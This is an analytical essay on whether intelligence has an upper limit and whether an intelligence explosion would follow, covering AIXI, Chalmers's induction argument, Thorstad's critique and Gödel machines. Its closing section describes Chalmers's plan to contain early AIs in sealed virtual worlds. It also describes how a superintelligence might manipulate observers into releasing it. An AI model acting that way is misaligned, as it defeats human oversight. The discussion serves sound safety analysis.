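Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can still come as close as one likes to AIXI's score on a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. Suppose each reward counts 5 per cent less than the one before. Rewards after the first 100 turns then make up only about 0.6 per cent of the total, so an agent that copies AIXI's first 100 moves from a stored table will score within that margin of AIXI, whatever it does afterwards. But if the environment can send just four different signals each turn, the table needs more than 10⁶⁰ entries, and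 the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. There is also no general method for working out the entries. The upper limit for agents that people could actually build may be much lower than AIXI's score, and nobody knows how much lower.

### A toy case with four environments

A small example shows how little the score may change when an agent's abilities change a lot. Suppose there are only four environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. An agent that masters an environment earns the full reward of 1 there, and otherwise it earns nothing. Mastering the three simplest environments gives a score of

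1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875.

Mastering the fourth environment as well raises the score to 0.9375, the maximum. If the first three are puzzles and the fourth is a world in which the agent has to design medicines, this last step may matter more to everyone than the other three combined. Yet it adds only 0.0625 to the score, an eighth of what the agent gained by mastering the first puzzle.

Real environments have much smaller weights. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, which is shorter than this paragraph, has a weight of about 10^(−301). But looking at a single environment's weight exaggerates the problem. Complex environments far outnumber simple ones, and an agent that learns faster in general would do better in a great many of them. Its score could then rise noticeably, though never above AIXI's.

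### Tic-tac-toe, chess and a change of scale

Hutter uses games to show how an upper limit on intelligence could affect an intelligence explosion. In a virtual world where the inhabitants only play tic-tac-toe, everyone could agree on what intelligence is. A game can go only 255,168 ways, and a player who never makes a mistake never loses. Children and simple learning programs can reach this level, after which more computing power cannot improve their play. A speed explosion in this world would produce more games per second but no intelligence explosion.

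Chess also has a best strategy, but it takes far too long to carry out. Players can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. A ceiling can matter long before anyone reaches it. The strongest chess programs already draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, so further improvements rarely change the result.

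Hutter then supposes that a perfect chess program has an intelligence of 1, and that at time *t*, for every *t* below 1, the best available program has an intelligence of *t*. Intelligence rises steadily and stops at 1, with no sign of an explosion. But someone could decide to measure it by

1/(1 − *I*)

where *I* is the original score. This formula ranks all players in the same order as before, but it goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1. By Hutter's strict definition, that is a mathematical singularity, although every program still plays exactly the same moves.

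The toy case behaves in the same way if the list of environments goes on forever, with each weight half of the one before.

| Environments mastered | Score | 1/(1 − score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | about a million |

Suppose that each generation of agents masters one more environment than its parents. The number of environments mastered then rises steadily, the score rises each time by half as much as in the previous generation, and the rescaled score doubles. One could describe the same history as steady progress, stagnation or exponential growth. If each generation also takes half as long as the last, as in the undelayed doubling series, the rescaled score becomes infinite after four years, while the original score only reaches 1.

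Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess. A program that scores 0.001 more than another seems only a tiny bit more intelligent, and a perfect program seems a thousand times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, but not infinitely more. For other purposes, the rescaled version is more natural. If *I* is the probability that an autopilot completes a flight safely, 1/(1 − *I*) is the average number of flights until it crashes. An improvement from 0.999 to 0.999999 hardly changes the share of safe flights, but it means a crash every million flights instead of every thousand, which passengers would consider more than a tiny improvement in safety. Which scale is better depends on its purpose and can't be derived from the mathematics of the measure.

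Chalmers noticed the same difficulty in his own argument for AI++. He says that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. In his example, intelligence rises by 10 per cent per generation. On a logarithmic measure, each generation adds the same fixed amount, which is an ever smaller percentage of the total, so the proportionality thesis fails even though the machines are the same.

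Chalmers therefore limits his argument to measures that agree reasonably well with our intuitive judgements of intelligence. He also suggests defining AI++ by a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. On the universal intelligence measure, that definition makes AI++ impossible if humans score above 0.01, because nothing can score above 1. Machines could still be far more intelligent than humans while scoring only slightly higher, because the measure may give similar scores to very different levels of ability. In the toy case, if a mouse masters the two simplest environments and a human the three simplest, the human scores only 1.17 times as much as the mouse, which understates how much more a human can do.

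### How far the ceiling is above us

Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score on their measure of intelligence. They expected humans to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for the information our senses provide, so some learning algorithms might do better than humans in environments that look nothing like ours. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the measure into a practical test isn't straightforward, because a computer can only get closer and closer to its exact value.

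Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the best that any agent can do, but he gives a reason to take the possibility seriously. He observes that behaviour that seemed irrational has often turned out to be rational once people understood its goal. Humans may be nearly optimal at achieving their goals and look foolish only to people who misjudge them. But the observation seems to be weak evidence, because one can make almost any behaviour look optimal with enough freedom in choosing its goal.

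Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit on intelligence. In his reply he repeats McDermott's remark that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible, and adds that it would be surprising even if the two were close. This is a good argument because humans built cities within a few thousand years of starting to farm, so we are probably not much more intelligent than a species has to be to do that. It doesn't establish how much more intelligent than us something could be, but it would be an odd coincidence if we were almost at the limit.

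Hutter points out that even if little room remains on the scale, it might decide who survives or holds power. He compares this to winning a race by a split second, but admits that the analogy is weak. It is stronger if the contest is repeated many times. A player who wins 51 per cent of her games is barely better than her opponent, but over 10,000 games she has about a 98 per cent chance of coming out ahead. Insiders who compete with each other millions of times could turn a negligible advantage into a nearly certain victory, and an outsider who looked only at their scores on the scale would then miss most of what was happening. Hutter expects such competition to push the insiders towards AIXI.

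If humans are close to the upper limit of intelligence, the insiders can differ from us only in speed and in how much information they have, so Hutter thinks outsiders could understand a slowed recording. His conclusion doesn't quite follow, because someone can achieve nearly as much as another person without understanding how that person does it. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces on the board. In one of them, the stronger side needs more than 500 moves to force a win, and even grandmasters can't see the purpose of most of those moves, however slowly they watch the game. The outsiders might understand much of a slowed recording, but being near the limit doesn't guarantee it.

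### What counts as simple

The measure depends on program length, and a program that is short on one reference machine may be long on another. In the toy case, an agent that masters only the fourth environment scores 0.0625, while an agent that masters the other three scores 0.875. On a reference machine that reverses the order of simplicity, the fourth environment has a weight of 1/2 and the first has 1/16. The same specialist then scores 0.5 and the other agent 0.4375.

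Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected its effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple. Changing the reference machine changes the length of every program by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. But a constant difference in length means a constant factor in weight, and if the imitating program is 100 bits long, that factor can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

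Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of reference machine can give any version of AIXI a score near the minimum. For each version, they construct an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to "hell", where the reward is zero forever, and every other first move leads to "heaven", where it is always the maximum. Some reference machine gives 99 per cent of the total weight to this environment. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

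A similar construction can leave a huge gap in the scale. If the first move decides between heaven and hell, and this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999. Someone who followed the scores of successive generations would see almost no change until one generation made a different first move, and then a jump that looks like an explosion.

Leike and Hutter agree that such perverse machines are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to define one by giving each machine a probability that depends on how easily the others can imitate it, but no stable set of probabilities exists. One could also require that the chosen machine and an ordinary one can imitate each other with short programs, but someone would first have to choose the ordinary machine, and the requirement would still allow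 some bad choices. For example, a machine that needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one can make AIXI follow a rule like "do nothing" out of fear of hell, unless AIXI expects to earn less than 1 per cent of the maximum that way.

Intelligence still has an upper limit, because on every reference machine the score stays below 1 and some agent has the highest score possible. But an agent with the highest score need not be the most intelligent by every standard. How close humans are to the limit is also much less definite, because it depends on the machine.

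*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports trying to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" You get the note only if you say yes. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent person would say yes again, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who does. Legg and Hutter want to reward the reasonable answer even though it is fatal here, because simple patterns usually continue. Someone who doubts that the world favours simple patterns has no reason to accept their weights.

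Finding a replacement for these weights is harder. There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same weight would make the total infinite. One could instead judge agents by their worst result, but every agent scores zero in an environment that never gives a reward, so all agents would be rated equally intelligent.

According to Chalmers, the philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that humans could devise a suitable measure, because any measure we come up with will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to capture. Chalmers replied that such a measure will at least capture something we care about, so an explosion in it would be enormously significant. He added that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure that humans didn't devise. Legg and Hutter would say they have found one, since computation isn't the product of any particular culture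 or species. But people still have to choose the reference machine, so Dennett's objection applies to their measure more than they allowed.

Chalmers's reply works well for an intelligence explosion but less well for an upper limit. If machines rapidly improve at something humans care about, that matters to us even if our measure leaves out other things. But machines that stop improving on our measure may still be improving in ways it leaves out. For example, a mathematician and a bright ten-year-old could both get the top score on a test of tic-tac-toe, but that wouldn't mean they had both reached the limit of intelligence.

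### Measures without a maximum

Other researchers have proposed formal measures on which no agent has the highest score. In 2011, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested testing agents in a guessing game. In each round, an opponent called an evader chooses 0 or 1, and the agent tries to guess which. Hibbard sorts evaders into levels by how much computing time they may use. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it eventually learns to predict every evader.

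There is no highest level. Anyone who knows a predictor's program can always write an evader that runs a copy of it and does the opposite of what it predicts. The evader needs more computing time than the predictor, so it belongs to a higher level. But a better predictor can defeat every evader on that level. It goes through all the programs that are fast enough, predicts that the evader will do what the first one would do, and moves to the next whenever it is wrong. It eventually reaches the right program and makes no more mistakes.

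Hibbard's measure and Legg and Hutter's disagree less than they seem to about whether intelligence has a limit. No computable agent reaches AIXI's score, but computable agents can come as close to it as one likes, so every computable agent has a better one above it on Legg and Hutter's scale too. The improvements on their scale add up to a finite amount, whereas each level on Hibbard's scale adds one. The rescaling 1/(1 − *I*) turned a bounded scale into an unbounded one in much the same way. An unbounded measure is therefore no stronger evidence for an explosion than a bounded one is against it.

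The mathematician Samuel Alexander used a measure of intelligence with no upper limit to argue against an intelligence explosion. In 2019 he proposed measuring an idealised reasoning agent by the ordinals it can recognise. Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond infinity, and there is no highest level for agents of this kind. Alexander proved that if such an agent builds another, knows the new agent's program, and knows that the new agent never believes anything false, then the builder must be on a higher level than the agent it builds. If every generation knew this much about its successor, intelligence would fall each time, and because a sequence of ordinals can't keep falling forever, the line of machines would have to end. The proof doesn't apply to builders who lack this knowledge, such as people who train large neural networks.

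## Whether each generation can build a better one

On Alexander's scale, a builder that fully understands its successor always ranks above it. The arguments of Good and Chalmers require the opposite, that each generation builds one more intelligent than itself, and that the gains don't shrink so quickly that they add up to very little. Hutter grants that the inhabitants of his virtual world can build a better next generation, but he doesn't say how much better, and most of the argument depends on that.

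### The induction

Chalmers calls the first AI+ "AI₁" and its creator, which may be a human or a machine, "AI₀". He writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them and doesn't count any later gain smaller than δ. AI₂ is then a system that AI₁ creates and that is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁, and so on. His argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ has three premises:

1. If AI+ exists, then AI₁ exists.
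2. If AIₙ exists, for any *n* above 0, then AIₙ₊₁ will exist, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.

The first premise is true by definition. The third depends on whether δ is a fixed amount or a ratio. Suppose humans score 100 on some scale. If each generation adds 10 points, reaching a hundred times the human score takes 990 generations. If each generation instead multiplies the score by 1.1, it takes 49. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio to avoid the objection that the gains never add up to the fixed multiple of human intelligence he requires for AI++.

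The second premise is the controversial one. AI₀ built AI₁, which is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ. The proportionality thesis is that this advantage lets AI₁ design systems that are better by δ than anything AI₀ could design. If so, AI₁ can build a system at least δ more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to that system. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, one value of δ and perhaps a hundred generations. The process could even start with a system well below the human level, as long as it can improve itself, though he isn't sure that such systems exist.

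Small changes to the thesis lead to very different results. In the table, the first gain is always 10 per cent, and levels are given as multiples of the starting level.

| Later gains | Level after 49 generations | Eventual limit | Generations needed for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 107 | None | 49 |
| Each 1% smaller than the last (10%, 9.9%, 9.8% …) | 42 | About 17,000 | 65 |
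| Each 5% smaller than the last (10%, 9.5%, 9.0% …) | 6.0 | About 7 | Never happens |
| 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3% …) | 1.6 | None | About 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Each half of the last (10%, 5%, 2.5% …) | 1.2 | 1.2 | Never happens |

Chalmers gives the halving series as an example of diminishing returns. Intelligence in that series levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. The series above it in the table has no limit but grows very slowly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that even gains that shrink like this make intelligence infinite in a finite time if the generations get shorter quickly enough. In the doubling series without construction delays, that would happen after four years. But after the 110 or so doublings that physics allows, intelligence would have risen by only about 70 per cent, compared with about 36,000-fold if every gain were 10 per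 cent. The total gain before something else ends the process therefore matters more than whether the gains ever stop.

### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Chalmers has a version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It uses a self-amplifying capacity *G*, such as programming ability, and another capacity *H* that people care about. *G*(*x*) is how much of *G* a system *x* has, and *G*′(*x*) is the highest level of *G* in any system that *x* could create. *G* is self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can create a system with more *G* than we have, and if whenever one system in the resulting line has more *G* than another, its *G*′ is higher by at least the same ratio.

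Let AI₀ be us, let AI₁ be a system we can build with more *G* than ours, and let δ be *G*(AI₁)/*G*(AI₀). Then

*G*′(AI₁) ≥ δ × *G*′(AI₀) ≥ δ × *G*(AI₁).

The first step is the second condition, and the second step holds because we could build AI₁. So AI₁ can build a system with at least δ times its own *G*, and that system can do the same. Reaching any fixed multiple of our own level therefore takes a finite number of generations. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations.

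Chalmers requires much less of *H*, which only has to pass any given level once *G* is high enough. In his example, a hundredfold rise in *H* requires a thousandfold rise in *G*, which takes 73 generations if *G* grows by 10 per cent in each. But his condition would also be met if *H* rose by only one point each time *G* grew tenfold. *G* would then grow exponentially while *H* gained a point every 24 generations or so. Chalmers says that *H* will explode along with *G*, which seems too strong in this case unless the generations also become much shorter.

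He admits that the connection between capacities is an open question. A better programmer may be no wiser or happier, but she might be better at creating happy systems. He thinks that would be enough for happiness to explode too, as long as the designers wanted it.

The restatement avoids the dispute about whether intelligence is one thing, but the proportionality thesis is still there as the second condition on *G*. Chalmers says little in its defence. He expects a gain of 10 per cent to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger still, and gives Alan Turing as an example of someone whose modest lead in design ability produced the computer. He also considers the possibility that designers who proceed by small improvements will get stuck, because every small change to their best design makes it worse. He thinks this unlikely, since there are so many different ways to change a mind,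 and designers can also leap to a quite different design that looks promising. (He calls this "hill-leaping", as opposed to hill-climbing.)

### McDermott on shrinking gains and extendible methods

McDermott objected that a series of gains, each exponentially smaller than the one before, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked δ, the minimum improvement a system needs to count as the next generation, which means that gains in the series can't shrink below δ. This definition makes the argument valid, but it doesn't guarantee that the next system will exist. If the gains halve, AI₁ will build something only 5 per cent better than itself, which is too small an improvement to count as AI₂, so premise 2 is false. Chalmers accepts that one could question this premise, but says that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to.

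McDermott also claimed that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, which requires a small extension, and that after that he expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods. He is right that the objection doesn't apply to his argument, but his expectation of ever better methods restates the proportionality thesis.

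A more technical version of the objection depends on the difference between solving a problem and checking a solution. Computer scientists use "P" for the problems that a computer can solve quickly and "NP" for those whose solutions it can check quickly, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most of them believe that the two are different (P ≠ NP). McDermott argued that if they are, there is no extendible method at all. (The journal printed a faulty draft of his paper by mistake, and he later made a corrected version available.)

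Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, replied that McDermott's definition of an extendible method is too strict. It requires every improved program to solve, in polynomial time, all problems up to a certain size in one of the hardest classes in NP, but an intelligence explosion only requires programs that vastly outperform humans. For example, nobody knows a method that quickly finds the shortest route through any set of cities, but in 2006 researchers found the provably shortest route through one set of 85,900 points. McDermott agreed when Muehlhauser sent him the reply, but it doesn't address McDermott's separate doubt about whether the methods we have are extendible *enough*.

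### Three other objections from the symposium

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that a machine can't create one of a higher computational class than its own. This is true of programs, because a program that writes and runs a second program has in effect computed everything the second one computes. So if AI++ had to do things that no Turing machine can do, no series of ordinary programs would lead to it.

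Chalmers sees no reason why a machine would have to leave its computational class to build a more intelligent one. If human brains are computable, mice and Einstein belong to the same class, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the top of it. Bringsjord's objection therefore fails, because it equates intelligence with computational class. Chalmers adds that a machine might escape its class by giving instructions to the physical world. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can calculate, a computer could still print the plans for a device that uses them. The inhabitants of a sealed virtual world couldn't do this, because everything they build is software, but Hutter assumes that there are no such processes.

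Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, held that designing a mind greater than our own would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answers that people could copy a brain without understanding it and later learn how it works by experimenting on the copy. Artificial evolution and machine learning could also produce minds quite unlike ours, which makes knowledge of our own less relevant. This seems right, since the programmers of AlphaZero couldn't have played Go at its level or explained how to. Ignorance may still slow progress, because designers who don't know why something works have to try many changes that don't help.

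Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit. At three points per decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best. Hanson also sees a gain in the intelligence of communities as large as the one from mouse to human, but that gain took about 100,000 years, and Chalmers says that Hanson gives no argument for expecting a similar one within centuries.

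The doubling times that Hutter reports imply that the world economy has doubled about 28 times in the last 100,000 years, more than half of them since the Industrial Revolution. At the present rate of one doubling every 15 years, another 28 would take about 420 years. If the intelligence of communities grows in step with their economies, Hanson's timescale is not absurd. But much of that growth came from having more people, and it isn't obvious that a community becomes more intelligent just by becoming larger. In any case, Hanson doesn't deny any of Chalmers's premises. If Hanson is right, there is an additional route to AI++.

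### The superteacher

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators examined the proportionality thesis, because he thinks the success of his argument may largely depend on it. A teacher in one of his audiences at Berkeley illustrated why. Suppose we train a superteacher, who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still. This would set off a "teaching explosion" and leave present-day education far behind.

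Hardly anyone would expect each generation of teachers to keep training a better one, although the argument for it has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that we may not be able to train a superteacher at all, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The pupils' brains also limit what even the best teacher can do. This limit is less serious for a machine designer, who can replace the brain. But the parody shows that the form of Good's argument isn't enough to establish its conclusion. Something about designing minds has to make the gains persist, and the fact that designing minds is an intellectual activity doesn't show that it does.

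### Gödel machines

In the symposium, Schmidhuber said that people should stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because AI research had nearly reached it. He was thinking of his Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help.

The machine begins with a program for its ordinary work, a formal description of its own hardware and software, whatever it knows about its environment, and a definition of the reward it should maximise. While it works, it searches through possible proofs. Suppose it has 800,000 steps left, needs 100 steps to solve each problem, and finds a rewrite of its program that would need only 50 but takes 1,000 steps to install. Its present program would solve another 8,000 problems, while the new one would solve 15,980. The machine switches once it has also proved that switching now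 is better than waiting while it looks for an even better rewrite.

Each rewrite is therefore an improvement, as long as the machine's axioms are true. But nothing guarantees that the improvements will be large. A Gödel machine could improve itself forever without ever becoming more than 21 per cent better than it was at the start. It might also miss good rewrites, since Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about programs have no proof in a given formal system. In practice, a bigger problem is that engineers can rarely prove in advance that a change to a learning program will help it in the real world, so they usually have to try it.

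Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess Schmidhuber's claim fully, but he thought some caution was advisable when AI researchers make bold claims for their own designs. He was also troubled that attempts to build Gödel machines lagged so far behind the theory. The best-known recent system with a similar name, the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses tests instead of proofs. In this system, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, a programming agent rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that perform well. It improves the tools and procedures around a language model, but not the model itself.

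### Alexander and the Knight-Darwin law

Charles Darwin and the horticulturist Thomas Knight held that any line of descent will end unless it occasionally includes a child with two parents. In 2020 Alexander extended his proof about idealised reasoning machines to show that, similarly, a line of machines must end if each one builds its successor alone and fully understands it.

The proof assumes that a parent knows its child's whole program and knows that the child never mistakes anything else for an ordinal. The parent can then define the smallest ordinal larger than every one the child will ever recognise, so it recognises an ordinal that the child can't. If two parents each know only half of the child's program, neither can define an ordinal in this way, and the child may rank above both.

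This proves less about self-improvement than it might seem to. The line has to end, but it can last for any finite number of generations. The first infinite ordinal is larger than every finite number, so a line that starts there can drop to a million and continue for a million more generations. Each generation might also be better than the last at everything else, because the scale doesn't measure how fast a machine learns or how well it writes programs.

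Whether the law applies depends on what each parent knows, not on how many parents there are. If both parents exchange notes until each knows the whole program and can see that it never goes wrong, the proof applies to each of them. The many inhabitants of Hutter's virtual world could divide the work, but even one of them could escape the law by knowing less about what she builds. Aleksander thought that building a better mind requires complete understanding, but on Alexander's scale, a builder who completely understands the result can't have built a mind better than her own. A builder who escapes the law can't be certain that her successor is reliable.

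### Thorstad's attack on the growth assumption

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, asks whether machine intelligence would keep growing as fast as an intelligence explosion requires, a question that contributors to the 2012 symposium left alone. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he denies that there is good reason to expect such growth. He thinks it is so unlikely to begin with that its defenders need very strong evidence. Fast growth often slows down, as human population growth did after a famous 1960 model predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

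Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the remaining fish are hard to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation), but by the 2000s they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

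This is a serious objection, but in the doubling series faster researchers could still outpace harder problems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out an equation from the economics of growth that shows when this happens:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the labour. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and *A* increases at a rate proportional to *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*). With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, even though ideas are getting harder to find. With the two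 values exchanged, each doubling takes about 15 per cent more time.

Examples from medicine and farming therefore can't settle the question, because new drugs don't make the people who look for drugs more productive. But the equation doesn't establish the proportionality thesis. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, *A* measures how much labour the computers can supply, not how intelligent the workers are, so the equation describes an explosion of efficiency.

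Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can be eliminated and the rest can't be reduced, the program can run at most ten times as fast. A different method can sometimes avoid the slow part, but a process with many parts can have bottlenecks in many places.

Thorstad also compares computing power with results. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

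How much this proves depends on the scale, at least for the games. Researchers rate players by Elo scores, a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that it is unclear whether progress in chess is linear or exponential. Thorstad could fairly reply that people who believe in an explosion should say which scale they mean and show that the ability to design machines grows in proportion on it, which Chalmers hasn't done.

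Thorstad is most convincing about Turing. One success at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about what happens after dozens of generations. It is also unclear whether the example measures intelligence, because Turing was probably not the most intelligent person of his time and his success seems to have depended on a talent for design. Chalmers could avoid this problem by letting *G* be design ability, but then Turing's machines would need design ability too, and it isn't obvious that they had any.

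Evolution might offer better evidence than a single inventor, since it shows a trend and not just one point. *New report*, which introduces Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, says that the central issue is what returns come from investing in cognition, and whether reinvesting them makes the process die out or blow up. Yudkowsky suggests that our ancestors' brains grew because each increase in size was becoming more valuable for survival, presumably thanks to better wiring. But brains didn't design their successors, and what helps an animal survive may not help it design minds, so the trend is only weak evidence about the proportionality thesis.

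### Replies to Thorstad

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a philosopher defended the hypothesis in a paper introduced by the forum post *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version from a weak one, which they think is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also present a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position, considering the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could quickly bring important changes. Both positions are reasonable, but defending the weak version concedes a good deal to Thorstad, who targets the strong one.

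The post led to an exchange about copying that also matters for a virtual world. Davidson and his co-author assume that doubling effective computing power roughly doubles the number of AI researchers. A commenter objected that the extra researchers would be identical clones, while each human researcher brings different ideas and training. The co-author asked him to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. Her copies, the co-author argued, could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less talented people. The commenter agreed that a few copies might work well, but thought a whole company of Avas would share all her blind spots. Both have a point, and the inhabitants of a virtual world could reduce the problem by copying a thousand different people, though some of them would be less talented.

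Diminishing returns remain the most serious objection to the induction. The other critics in the symposium mostly attacked things that Chalmers doesn't need, such as a higher computational class or a single method that works forever. Thorstad challenges the assumption that gains won't shrink too quickly, which the induction requires. Thorstad hasn't shown that they will, but Chalmers has given little reason to think they won't, and the burden of proof is on Chalmers because he claims that AI++ will follow.

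The inhabitants could measure the gain from each generation to the next, but they could learn little from the first few measurements about whether intelligence would eventually level off. If every generation is 10 per cent better than the last, intelligence rises 1.61-fold over five generations. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is 5 per cent smaller than the one before, it rises 1.54-fold. A test could easily miss this difference, although intelligence grows without limit in the first case and levels off at about seven times its starting level in the second.

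## What a closed world lacks: outside data and new hardware

The gains from one generation to the next may shrink because good ideas get harder to find, or because the designers run out of outside data and new computers, which they can't make for themselves. A sealed virtual world receives neither, so its inhabitants have to improve themselves with what they had at the start. The insiders Hutter describes are better off, since they can look out and send blueprints to real factories, but the faster they run, the closer they come to being sealed in. At a speed ratio of a million, they get one day's news from outside every 2,700 subjective years.

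### Heylighen's brain in a vat

Philosophers sometimes imagine a brain in a vat that receives artificial experiences from a computer. Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, used this image against Chalmers in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He argues that intelligence can't arise in such a closed system because it is rooted in a high-bandwidth exchange with the outside world through the senses and muscles. According to Awret, Heylighen expects that confining an AI to a virtual environment would greatly reduce its abilities, and he doubts that anyone could simulate senses that evolution has honed for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks superhuman intelligence can emerge only from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain.

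The objection about outside data is weaker for uploads than for minds that grow up inside the computer. The upload of a forty-year-old sailor keeps what she learned from forty years in the real world. Her designed descendants would have to learn about the sea from her or from a simulated sea.

Two other contributors to the 2012 symposium had related worries. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that AI would leave out understanding, which she thought depends on consciousness. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn made a similar point about culture. According to Awret, Nunn thought that information is contextual by nature, so a signal's meaning depends on its surroundings. For instance, a nod means yes in most countries but traditionally no in Bulgaria.

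Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't require intelligence to be information processing. He says the same argument works if intelligence is equated with understanding. If people can build a machine that understands as much as they do, and then one that understands more, that machine can build others that understand more still. Engineers can provide a body and culture by giving an AI a robot body and putting it among other intelligent systems, or by simulating a brain along with its physical and cultural surroundings. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers answers that Heylighen's only reason is that values require a rich environment, which an AI could have.

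Substituting "understanding" is easy, but someone would have to show that understanding more brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create minds that understand. The reply about surroundings is better, though it covers only part of what an outside world provides. Suppose a simulated environment sends an inhabitant ten million bits per subjective second, or about 10¹⁶ bits in thirty years. If the program that generates her surroundings is 10¹⁰ bits long, a little more than a gigabyte, then everything she has seen follows from that program, her own actions and perhaps some random numbers. She can practise walking, haggling and raising children for as long as she likes, which seems to be what Heylighen's argument about senses and muscles requires, but she can't find out the depth of a real ocean trench unless someone put it into the program.

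A world with many inhabitants could develop its own culture, but it might lack variety. Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's secret weapon*, argues that the power of cumulative culture comes from people deliberating together, which works better when they are sufficiently different. Even AIs smarter than us would therefore have a reason to value our survival, because we could offer a different point of view. But at a speed ratio of a million, Hutter's insiders would wait 114 subjective years for a human who needed an hour to think. They would probably do better to create variety themselves, for example by raising children in several isolated simulated cultures.

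### Chalmers on the limits of virtual worlds

Chalmers (2010) had doubts about how far an intelligence explosion could go in a virtual world. He recommended creating the first AIs in such worlds for safety, so that people could observe them before giving them any power over ours. He concluded that stopping all information from leaking out, though ideal, is impossible or at least pointless, because watching a virtual world lets information out of it. A superintelligence that knew something about human psychology could then act in ways that would get its observers to release it. He therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in as well. He argued that people should not talk to the inhabitants or give them human texts, and should leave as few hints as possible that somebody designed their world. These precautions would also deprive the inhabitants of most of the outside data that might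 make them more intelligent.

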